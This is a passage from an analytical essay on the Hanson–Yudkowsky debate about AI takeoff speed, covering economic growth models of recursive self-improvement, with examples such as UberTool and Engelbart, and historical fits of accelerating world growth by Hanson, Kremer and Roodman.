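The hundred advances are only an illustration, but Hanson used both the 1 in 200 chance and the 10 per cent margin in the interview. He concluded that there would probably be plenty of warning, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. He based that estimate on the views of experienced AI researchers, who he thought agreed that they weren't close, rather than on the pattern of small gains, which doesn't show how many gains are left.

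Small gains also don't guarantee steady progress. In the example, every advance takes two years on average, however many have come before. If each one instead shortened the wait for the next by 5 per cent, all hundred would arrive in about forty years, and the last few would be days apart. Progress would have accelerated enormously without any great discovery. So Hanson's evidence counts much more against a sudden breakthrough than against a feedback loop made of small steps.

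He did argue that economic growth has been steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. That makes sense for the economy as a whole, but it applies less clearly to AI research, where an innovation could be quite large compared with the field it speeds up.

### Content and architecture

Hanson argued that minds, like cities, work well when a great many interdependent details are right, so designers would have to improve them gradually. In a 2010 post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, because people want to be near the others there. Anyone who discovered a deep theory of cities could buy cheap land somewhere else, build a better New York and make trillions. But nobody worries about this happening, because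 nobody expects to find such a theory.

He therefore expected most gains to come from *content*, meaning the facts, skills and specialised tools a mind has accumulated, and fewer from *architecture*, the mind's overall design. In the AI Impacts interview he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, an AI can't become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself, because it still has to acquire the content.

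In 2008 the argument over content centred on Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Hanson liked it, but Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has much the same broad structure as ours and is far more sophisticated than Cyc. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but you can't explain to it what they mean. He thought Cyc was in a worse position, because facts are no use to a system without the machinery to understand them. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that nobody could train a chimpanzee to do. He thought nobody knew the best place to start, and he didn't claim it was answering encyclopedia questions.

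In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that, to change his mind, he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him, but he reads the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain.

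Both sides can use that finding. For Hanson, it suggests that people came to dominate the planet by accumulating knowledge over many generations, with no great leap in design. Yudkowsky could reply that a few modest changes to the brain made this accumulation possible, and that chimpanzees, which lack those changes, never began it. Both readings allow that architecture can make a great deal of content possible, but they differ on how quickly the content would follow. The human case doesn't settle that for a machine that could read everything people have already written.

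### Would the gains spread?

Hanson thought that an AI project that found a way to improve faster than its rivals would struggle to keep the advantage to itself. In *Friendliness Factors* he listed factors that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. A winner that needs inputs from other firms shares some of its gains with them. Rivals copy good ideas when information leaks out, and shared standards make leaked ideas easier to use. The first form of life seems to have left no trace of any competitors, but the transitions to farming and industry were much less one-sided. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

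Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay in the system where they were made. He argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AI systems with different designs can't easily exchange what they have learned. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. Programmers in 2008 could give a new chess program a database of old games, but the program had to do its own learning. Changes to a system's code would be even harder to share. An AI could alter its own code much more easily than it could sell the alteration to a system with a different design.

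He thought major insights might still be worth selling, but only to systems that already understood AI theory. By that stage, one of them would probably have taken off. Even if AI systems did trade improvements with one another, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains.

This disagreement is about where growth happens. Speed is a separate question, since a whole economy of AI systems could grow very fast while sharing everything, and one isolated system could grow slowly. The disagreement also depends on facts that can change, such as whether developers use similar designs. Yudkowsky was describing the field in 2008, when the designs people proposed for general AI had almost nothing in common.

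### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. He noted that people often use one kind of tool to improve another. Better lathes might help make better drills, which help make better lathes. When such a loop is short and strong, the tools in it can improve very quickly for a while. But Hanson thought that these bursts usually ended, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

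Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors considering a company called UberTool, which claims to have found an especially good set of tools. It plans to spend millions using these tools to improve one another, and to keep the main improvements secret. It expects that by the time it emerges, its costs will be so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains or human brains. Farming was on Hanson's list of such innovations, but Yudkowsky thought it set too low a standard.

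Hanson's closest real example was Engelbart's team, which built tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated them to about a thousand computer professionals, most of whom had never seen a mouse, hypertext, email or video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have had a chance. But the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at making tools.

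Hanson thought the team lacked more than a few important ideas. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software, because a good tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

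Yudkowsky's short answer was that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive. Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that even a large gain doesn't help much if it happens only once. He argued that a gain matters to the extent that it speeds up the next one, and he gave two reasons why that effect was small.

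The first reason is that most thinking happens out of sight. Cutting and pasting on a screen is much easier than retyping a page, so Engelbart might have expected a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive. But a word processor doesn't help with the hard part, which is thinking of something to write. If he overestimated tenfold how much of writers' effort went into retyping, the real gain would be 2 per cent.

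The second is that most progress comes from elsewhere. If a company produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own research 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky gave another example in which a 50 per cent gain leads to further gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. Multiplied together, these make the company about 67 per cent more productive, which won't help much if the outside world has a thousand times as many brains.

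Yudkowsky also pointed out that Engelbart had never tried to take over the world, though his mouse came to be used almost everywhere. It spread slowly through the whole economy, as Hanson would expect. The two men largely agreed on this history but disagreed about what would change if the tool were itself a mind.

In Yudkowsky's view, such a mind could do the hidden thinking that Engelbart's computers had left to people, and perhaps the work that outsiders had supplied, so the feedback loop could become strong. Hanson thinks it would still need thousands of small improvements that no single group could easily find. Engelbart's failure fits both accounts. It is good evidence that clever people with a good plan can overestimate a feedback loop, but we can't infer from it what would happen once the people are no longer needed.

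### Several abstractions fit the same past

The Engelbart case illustrates a more general problem with testing ideas on history. Yudkowsky argued in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that you do much of the forecasting when you choose an abstraction. If you use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, you have already made most of the argument that AI will resemble the others.

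Yudkowsky returned to the hammer example to show how people choose abstractions. Hanson had said that the difficulty of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its mass and volume. But a thin metal pin ten feet long would be a nuisance to carry even though it has very little volume, so shape must matter too. People know this because they can picture trying to fit the pin into the bag. The choice of mass and volume therefore already relied on an idea of causes, and Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to state his own idea of the causes at work in AI.

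Yudkowsky's *Underconstrained Abstractions* adds that the same history can support several abstractions, which may give different answers about a new case. Suppose, for example, that computer chips have doubled in speed every two years since records began, and that the researchers have always thought at the same speed. Here are three rules that fit those records perfectly, with what each implies if the researchers start to think ten times faster.

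| What a doubling takes | Doubling time in the past | With researchers ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| two years on the calendar | 2 years | 2 years |
| two years of thinking | 2 years | about 10 weeks |
| one year of thinking, then one year of factory work | 2 years | about 1 year and 5 weeks |

More records of the same kind won't help you choose between these rules. You would need a case in which the researchers' speed had changed, or separate evidence about how they spend their time.

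Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and that people can only make sense of it with ideas they got from older things. That is true, but it doesn't settle which ideas to use. His stronger answer was that economists offer more than a list of past growth rates. When Yudkowsky claimed that economists don't study where discoveries come from, Hanson directed him to the research on economic growth, including Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, and Yudkowsky withdrew the claim. Economists can therefore write down all three rules in the table and argue about which is right.

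Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions that they could have tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This concession means that his rule, even when people follow it properly, can leave them unprepared for one of the biggest changes in history. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's method would have done better, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that he would have foreseen squirrels from watching the first molecule copy itself.

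Hanson has kept to his position, and in *Foom update* (2022) he applied it to the control of AI. He observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it. Someone in the year 1000, for example, couldn't have done much useful thinking about how to control cars. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also stresses continuity with the past, and predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. It separates the invention of new AI methods from their application and adoption, each of which happens at its own pace. This distinction is useful here because AI research could speed up a great deal while most businesses went on changing slowly.

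### Who has to make the case

In 2008 Hanson said it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a single AI was likely to suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson was right, because the forecast depends on three separate claims: that progress will be fast, that the gains will stay in one place, and that there will be little warning. Pointing out that AI is unlike anything before it doesn't establish any of them.

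But anyone who extends an old pattern to a new case is also making a claim. Suppose doctors have tested a drug on thousands of adults and now want to give it to a newborn. They know that the liver clears the drug and that a newborn's liver works differently, so they can't conclude from the adult trials, however many there were, that the usual dose is safe. They can't work out the right dose from what they know about the liver either, and would have to find out how quickly newborns clear the drug.

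Similarly, if there is good reason to think that progress depends on who does the research, past growth rates become a less reliable guide once AI systems do it. This should make forecasters less certain, but it doesn't justify adopting Yudkowsky's steep curve. Forecasters should also discount the past only when a difference is relevant to the forecast. Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so if any difference were enough, they could never learn from the past.

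Yudkowsky used much the same rule as Hanson when it suited his argument, extending a pattern from the past as Hanson did with growth. He observed that AI programs in 2008 didn't share what they had learned, expected this to continue, and said that anyone who disagreed would have to make the case.

At their Oxford meeting, Hanson had also suggested using production functions, formulas that relate output to inputs such as workers and machines. An economist can use one to model AI systems taking over from human researchers and ask how much faster ideas would arrive. This puts Yudkowsky's feedback loop into the kind of model Hanson trusted and represents its strength as a number that researchers can try to measure.

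## The growth-model view: the outcome depends on quantities that can be estimated

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a formula for how research produces ideas, which was an obvious starting point for Hanson's suggestion about production functions. Many recent models of recursive self-improvement build on the formula. The economists who use it claim that AI progress will keep speeding itself up if certain quantities are large enough.

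### Jones's formula

Leaving out a constant that sets the overall pace, the formula is:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. When economists apply the formula to AI, A usually stands for *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the compute, A doubles.

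The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them raises the rate by only about 52 per cent, because some researchers work on the same ideas or get in one another's way.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Developers made easy gains by removing duplicated text from training data and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. They can't make either discovery again, so the next gain of the same size takes more work.

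Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows for any β above zero, because each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The next doubling then takes 23 per cent longer if β is 0.3 and 87 per cent longer if β is 0.9.

Technology has nonetheless kept growing at a fairly steady rate in many fields, because the number of researchers has grown too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all fit this pattern. As Ord explains, Jones's original paper suggested that the extra people could come from a feedback loop, in which better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially and this growth drove the exponential rise in technology.

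The formula also shows how much a field must expand its research staff to keep technology growing at a constant rate. L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the number of researchers must be multiplied by 2^(β/λ) each time technology doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, each doubling requires 41 per cent more researchers, and if β is 0.9, it requires 2.8 times as many. Calculating this multiplier for the chip industry would quantify the point one of Yudkowsky's commenters made about its growing research staff.

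### When AI systems supply the labour

Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people and have taken over all of it. The amount of research labour then depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run:

L = compute × A

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's formula gives:

dA/dt = compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

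When compute is constant, this becomes the basic growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p > 1, that is, when λ > β.

The same condition can be stated in terms of staff. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If the laboratory then needs only 41 per cent more researchers to keep up its pace, it has more than enough, and the next doubling comes sooner. If it needs 2.8 times as many, the doubled workforce is too small, and the next doubling takes longer.

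Economists usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It measures how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. According to Chan and colleagues, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as r stays above 1.

Solomonoff's speed explosion is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that nobody duplicates anyone else's work and ideas never get harder to find. These values make p equal to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Jones's formula also allows less optimistic values of λ and β.

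The AI researchers in this model increase in number but not in intelligence, so Ord prefers to call the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also use them to make smarter systems.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

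With β at 0.3, that factor is about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 81 per cent as long as the last. The times add up to a finite total:

6 + 4.9 + 4.0 + 3.2 + … ≈ 32 months

With β at 0.9, each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last. Efficiency still grows without limit, but more and more slowly. The table also includes the case in between, where λ and β are equal.

| β (with λ = 0.6) | r | Successive doubling times (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
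|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | about 28 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | about 5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 | about 15 years |

Like the earlier singularities, the 32-month endpoint isn't a literal forecast, since infinite efficiency would mean running a researcher on no compute at all. The calculation reaches infinity only because it holds λ and β constant forever and sets no minimum time for a round of improvement. The fiftieth doubling, for example, would take about ten minutes. The useful predictions are the earlier ones, such as the thousandfold gain after 28 months.

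These cases also show that r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last, and the doubling times add up to about seven and a half years.

The ratio r is much easier to measure than λ and β separately. When efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, for example, r is 1. But infinitely many pairs of λ and β would fit the same record. Several researchers have estimated r this way, which lets them say whether progress would accelerate under full automation, but not how abruptly.

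A low r doesn't rule out dramatic change either. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. If a laboratory's research workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger and λ were 0.6, progress would be about 63 times faster even before the feedback loop had any effect.

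With β at 0.9, that advantage would shrink with every doubling, but efficiency would double about twenty times before progress fell back to its old pace. If doublings had previously taken six months, the laboratory would fit ten years of progress into a little over two years. This would be an intelligence explosion in the sense of compressing years of progress into months, even though the acceleration wasn't self-sustaining. The calculation leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it probably exaggerates the jump, but it shows that a large speed-up doesn't require r to exceed 1.

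### When people still do part of the work

The condition that λ must exceed β assumes that AI systems do all the research. To cover the period in which people and AI systems share it, Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram of which quantities affect which others. They give each arrow an *elasticity*, meaning the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the diagram passes a simple test:

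1. Find every path by which algorithmic efficiency affects the speed of its own improvement.
2. Multiply the elasticities along each path.
3. Add up the paths and see whether the total exceeds 1.

In the simplest version, existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones in two ways. They directly make new ideas easier or harder to find, and in Jones's formula the elasticity of this direct effect is 1 − β. They also act through AI capability, because better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which add to research effort and so improve the algorithms faster.

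If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.3, the direct path contributes 0.7. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI systems useful enough to raise total research effort by 0.2 per cent, the path through capability contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because a 1 per cent rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.6 per cent. The total is 0.82, so a feedback loop exists but isn't strong enough to sustain acceleration. If AI systems later take on more of the work and the 0.2 rises to 0.6, the total becomes 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06 and progress accelerates.

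The break-even point in this example is 0.5, which is 1/r. More generally, acceleration is self-sustaining if r times the response of research effort to a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is above 1. Under full automation, if algorithmic gains only multiply the number of AI researchers, the response is 1 and the test reduces to the earlier one, r > 1. If r is 2, self-sustaining acceleration could begin while people were still doing much of the research. If r is below 1, the response has to be greater than 1, which could happen if better algorithms made AI researchers more skilful as well as cheaper to run.

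The total elasticity is the AI equivalent of Fermi's multiplication factor, which Yudkowsky lacked in 2008, but its threshold has a different meaning. The reaction in a pile grows exponentially when the factor is just above 1, whereas AI progress is already exponential when the total elasticity is exactly 1, and above 1 its growth rate keeps rising. The total also quantifies Yudkowsky's point, in his reply to Hanson, that loops differ in strength.

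According to METR, the least certain link is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Part of it can be estimated using a standard result from economics. If a laboratory divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. So if 20 per cent of the budget goes on running AI researchers, 1 per cent more AI labour should add about 0.2 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much laboratories spend this way, and their first attempt to put numbers into the test is, in METR's words, "very loose".

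The test also applies only to a particular moment, because elasticities can change. Suppose AI systems are mainly good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses half of what the chips can do, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress could pass the test for a while and then fail it once the code was close to that limit, unless AI systems had meanwhile become good at improving something else.

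### Automating research task by task

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic study of recursive self-improvement to two works. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out under what conditions automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023 Tom Davidson developed one of the first formal models of an AI takeoff, centred on compute.

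Aghion and his co-authors divided the work of an economy into tasks that machines gradually take over, and emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. According to Tadepalli, their reason was the Baumol effect, in which rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth if other essential tasks lag behind. For example, if AI systems write a research team's code instantly but people still have to choose every experiment, choosing experiments soon takes up almost all the team's time.

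Tadepalli applies this approach to AI research, partly because of a weakness in Jones's formula. The formula adds all research labour into a single total, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the formula, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a much more capable one.

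The new model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute. Tadepalli finds that self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and that gains in one can't make up for a lack of the other.

If AI labour is unlimited and research needs every task in fixed proportions, the human staff are the only limit on research. If AI systems then become capable of doing half of the tasks that people still do, the same staff can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, so total research can double. It can double again each time the human share of tasks halves, even though that share never reaches zero. Research can therefore keep accelerating without being fully automated, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough.

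But AI labour is limited. If the number of chips is fixed and efficiency doesn't improve, each newly automated task spreads the same AI workforce more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers in Jones's model.

This version fits better with Hanson's view of intelligence as a large collection of tools, because AI systems can learn to do each task separately. It also gives forecasters more to measure. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that similar measurements could work in any field of research, from cancer treatment to software. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining bottlenecks hold back progress.

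### Revenue and compute

The discussion so far has held compute constant, but better AI systems earn money, which can pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops in one model. In the technological loop, research in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help people develop better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

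Hanson's lathes and drills were a small network of this sort. UberTool's investors could use the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive to ask how much each tool improves the others, and whether these gains together outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues model revenue and spending in more detail, for either a whole economy or a single company. A company can spend its revenue on compute and data for training, which makes its AI systems more capable and brings in more revenue. This loop could run without any new algorithms. The company can also buy compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, both of which speed up the search for better algorithms.

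The strengths of these loops add together. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, measured as r times the response of research effort. If revenue spent on training adds 0.2 and revenue spent on research compute adds 0.2, the total is 1.1, so the loops together can sustain acceleration even though none of them could alone.

Whether acceleration counts as self-sustaining depends on which inputs a model treats as external. If a laboratory's progress speeds up only because it keeps buying chips, a modeller who treats chips as an outside input will say the acceleration isn't self-sustaining, while one who includes the customers whose money paid for the chips may say it is. Both can be correct, so forecasters need to specify which inputs they are holding constant.

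The financial loop is slower than the software loop, however, because chip production and construction take years, while a laboratory can start using a better AI system in its research almost immediately. The financial loop also needs customers or investors. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything people will pay for, so the software loop could speed up while revenue lagged. Investors can make up the shortfall for a time by paying for chips in advance, but then the financial loop depends on their expectations as well as on what the AI systems can do.

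Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other fields, produced a singularity within six years, even with bottlenecks, as long as automation advanced quickly enough. The six-year figure has the same problem as the 32 months in the earlier example. The more informative result is that, with software research fully automated, fairly little automation was needed in other fields.

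Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of full automation and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. The economic loop therefore matters more for predicting the growth of the whole economy, as Hanson did, than for predicting the efficiency of algorithms.

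### How far the models settle the dispute

The growth models combine a formula like Hanson's with Yudkowsky's feedback loop, but neither man's forecast follows without further assumptions. Yudkowsky's steep curve requires λ to be well above β, or strong contributions from other loops, while Hanson's gradual curve requires the loops to stay weak.

But the evidence for the combined model isn't as good as the evidence for the original formula. By Hanson's rule, economists have tested only half of the combined model. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas has raised the rate of discovery by well under 1 per cent, which is good evidence that human researchers face diminishing returns. No comparable history exists for the other half, L = compute × A, because no industry has had researchers that it could copy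 on to more chips.

The historical data also cover a narrow range of situations. Efficiency and research effort rose together, so there are hardly any cases in which a field at an early stage suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers. Full automation could cause such an increase, and a formula that fits the gradual rise very well might still predict the effects of a sudden one incorrectly.

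Existing estimates of λ may not apply to AI researchers, because economists derive them from people working in parallel, who duplicate one another's efforts. A laboratory could use a gain in efficiency to run the same number of AI researchers twice as fast, which needn't cause any extra duplication, so the right value of λ might be closer to 1 than the human data suggest. But copies of one AI system might all think of the same ideas, so duplication could also be worse than it is among people. Past data can't settle this, because human researchers can't be sped up or copied in these ways.

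Assuming that λ and β are constant is also a problem outside the range of the data, because economists chose this form for convenience and another might fit better there. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by using current elasticities. Their test therefore describes the present more reliably, but it can't be used to predict how long an acceleration would last. To predict the whole curve, they would have to predict how the elasticities will change, which is a new version of the problem that Good left unsolved.

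Still, the models can be shown to be wrong in ways that the arguments of 2008 couldn't, and some of the checks are possible before full automation. If AI assistance doubled a laboratory's research effort while its level of technology and other inputs stayed the same, a λ of 0.6 would make algorithmic progress about 52 per cent faster. If progress didn't speed up at all, or became five times faster, that value of λ would be wrong for AI research, and perhaps the formula would be too.

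## What past accelerations in growth can tell us

The growth models describe a process with no direct precedent, because no industry has been able to copy its researchers. The closest precedent is the world economy, where for most of history better ideas led to more food and more people, who then had more ideas. Its growth has sped up at least twice. Hanson wanted people to test an abstraction on familiar cases before trusting it on remote ones. His own comparisons with the past should be tested the same way, by checking whether they have predicted anything.

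### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with rare jumps between them. Hanson fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economist Brad De Long, who derived the older ones from population estimates. The formula joining the curves allows a new way of growing to either replace the old one or build on it.

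| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 9.2 |

World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which differs from the figure in the last row. In his fit, industry builds on farming and takes over gradually, so the economy was still partway through the transition.

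Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. Hanson's third comparison was the jump from the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, to the growth of the first human economy. He assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of these three. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each jump gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

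Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from how he joined the curves. When he just added exponential curves, he needed four, and the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. The extra curve doubles every 58 years and splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. If the next jump could be as small as one of those, the new doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's summaries also varied. The June 1998 version of *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of a later version said only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

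Hanson gave a simpler account in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. It puts the past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and the next doubling time at a week to a month. But dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. The published range makes more sense if Hanson started from the six-year figure in his earlier work.

We can also learn only a limited amount from so few jumps. Suppose Hanson was right that their sizes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. After three draws, the fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size, so it has only a 50 per cent chance of falling within the range of the first three. If we leave out brains, which aren't an economy, there are only two draws, and the chance that the next falls between them is one in three. These odds assume that there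 will be another jump, which the past jumps don't establish.

Hanson's dates are even less precise. The hunting economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy about seven. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so on that pattern the next jump in growth was overdue. If the industrial economy instead doubles sixteen times, as brain size did, the jump comes in about 2075.

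Hanson tested his curves by using only data up to 1900 to predict the growth of world product by 2000. The version with four curves predicted 35-fold growth, impressively close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it dated industry's takeover to 2060. The industrial revolution was already well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the curves can follow a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

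### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) modeled growth without dividing history into separate eras. In his model, a larger population has more ideas, and because everyone can use the same idea, technology improves faster. Better technology then supports a larger population. *A note on historical economic growth* describes this loop as ideas leading to more output, then more people, then more ideas. In this model, growth speeds up continually, and farming and industry are parts of one curve.

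*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a curve of this kind to world product since 10,000 BC. It also allows for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Its preferred estimate corresponds to a p of about 1.55 in the basic growth equation, which means each doubling should take about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Kremer's estimates from population correspond to a p slightly above 2, where each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

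Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predictions of Roodman's fitted model, a close fit for four parameters over twelve thousand years. But because p is above 1, the curve ends in a singularity, with a median date of 2047.

The model's errors also follow a pattern. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution, and has fallen increasingly short of its predictions since 1960. If the model had captured the main causes of growth, its errors should look random. The model does much worse on income per person, which reaches infinity before 6600 BC in the typical simulated history.

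Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume. He also points out that standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input, such as technology, grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. An unstable economy could also collapse. When Roodman let production use up natural resources in one simulation, output began to explode and then fell to zero.

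Researchers have used curves like this to forecast dates since 1960, when the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 estimates of world population. They predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

| Data | Data end | When the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Population, von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2026 |
| World product, Hanson's best single curve | 2000 | 2004 |
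| World product, Roodman using De Long's figures | 2000 | 2022 |
| World product, Roodman's own series | 2000 | 2031 |
| World product, Roodman's own series | 2019 | 2047 |
| Population alone, Roodman | 2019 | 2175 |

Roodman's dates are medians. Two of the dates in the table have already passed, and adding nineteen years of data to Roodman's own series made its date sixteen years later, because growth didn't speed up as the curve required. Without random shocks, a curve with a p of 1.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would already have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of about 3.7 per cent a year.

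Hanson's preferred curves didn't predict the slowdown either. They imply that world product should have doubled from its 2000 level by about 2013. Measurement may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual growth, because De Long's figures allow for better and more varied goods, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

Population followed von Foerster's curve for longer. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall below it in about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the start of the divergence in the late 1970s.

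Falling birth rates explain much of this failure. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, so extra output no longer produced as many extra people. The failure since 1960 is therefore compatible with Kremer's mechanism, and AIs that do research might restore the link, because a richer economy could run more of them. But nobody could have told from the curve that the link was about to weaken. A forecaster would have had to study why people have children, the kind of causal detail that an outside view leaves out.

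There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the last part of such a curve. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a model in which people become more productive as their numbers grow. The derivation is approximate and works only while this effect is small. The effect becomes large as population grows, so the approximation fails before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

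### Other ways to read the record

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth has followed a single accelerating curve. He agreed that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thought a one-off change explained this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years. He called most of the data from before modern times extremely unreliable.

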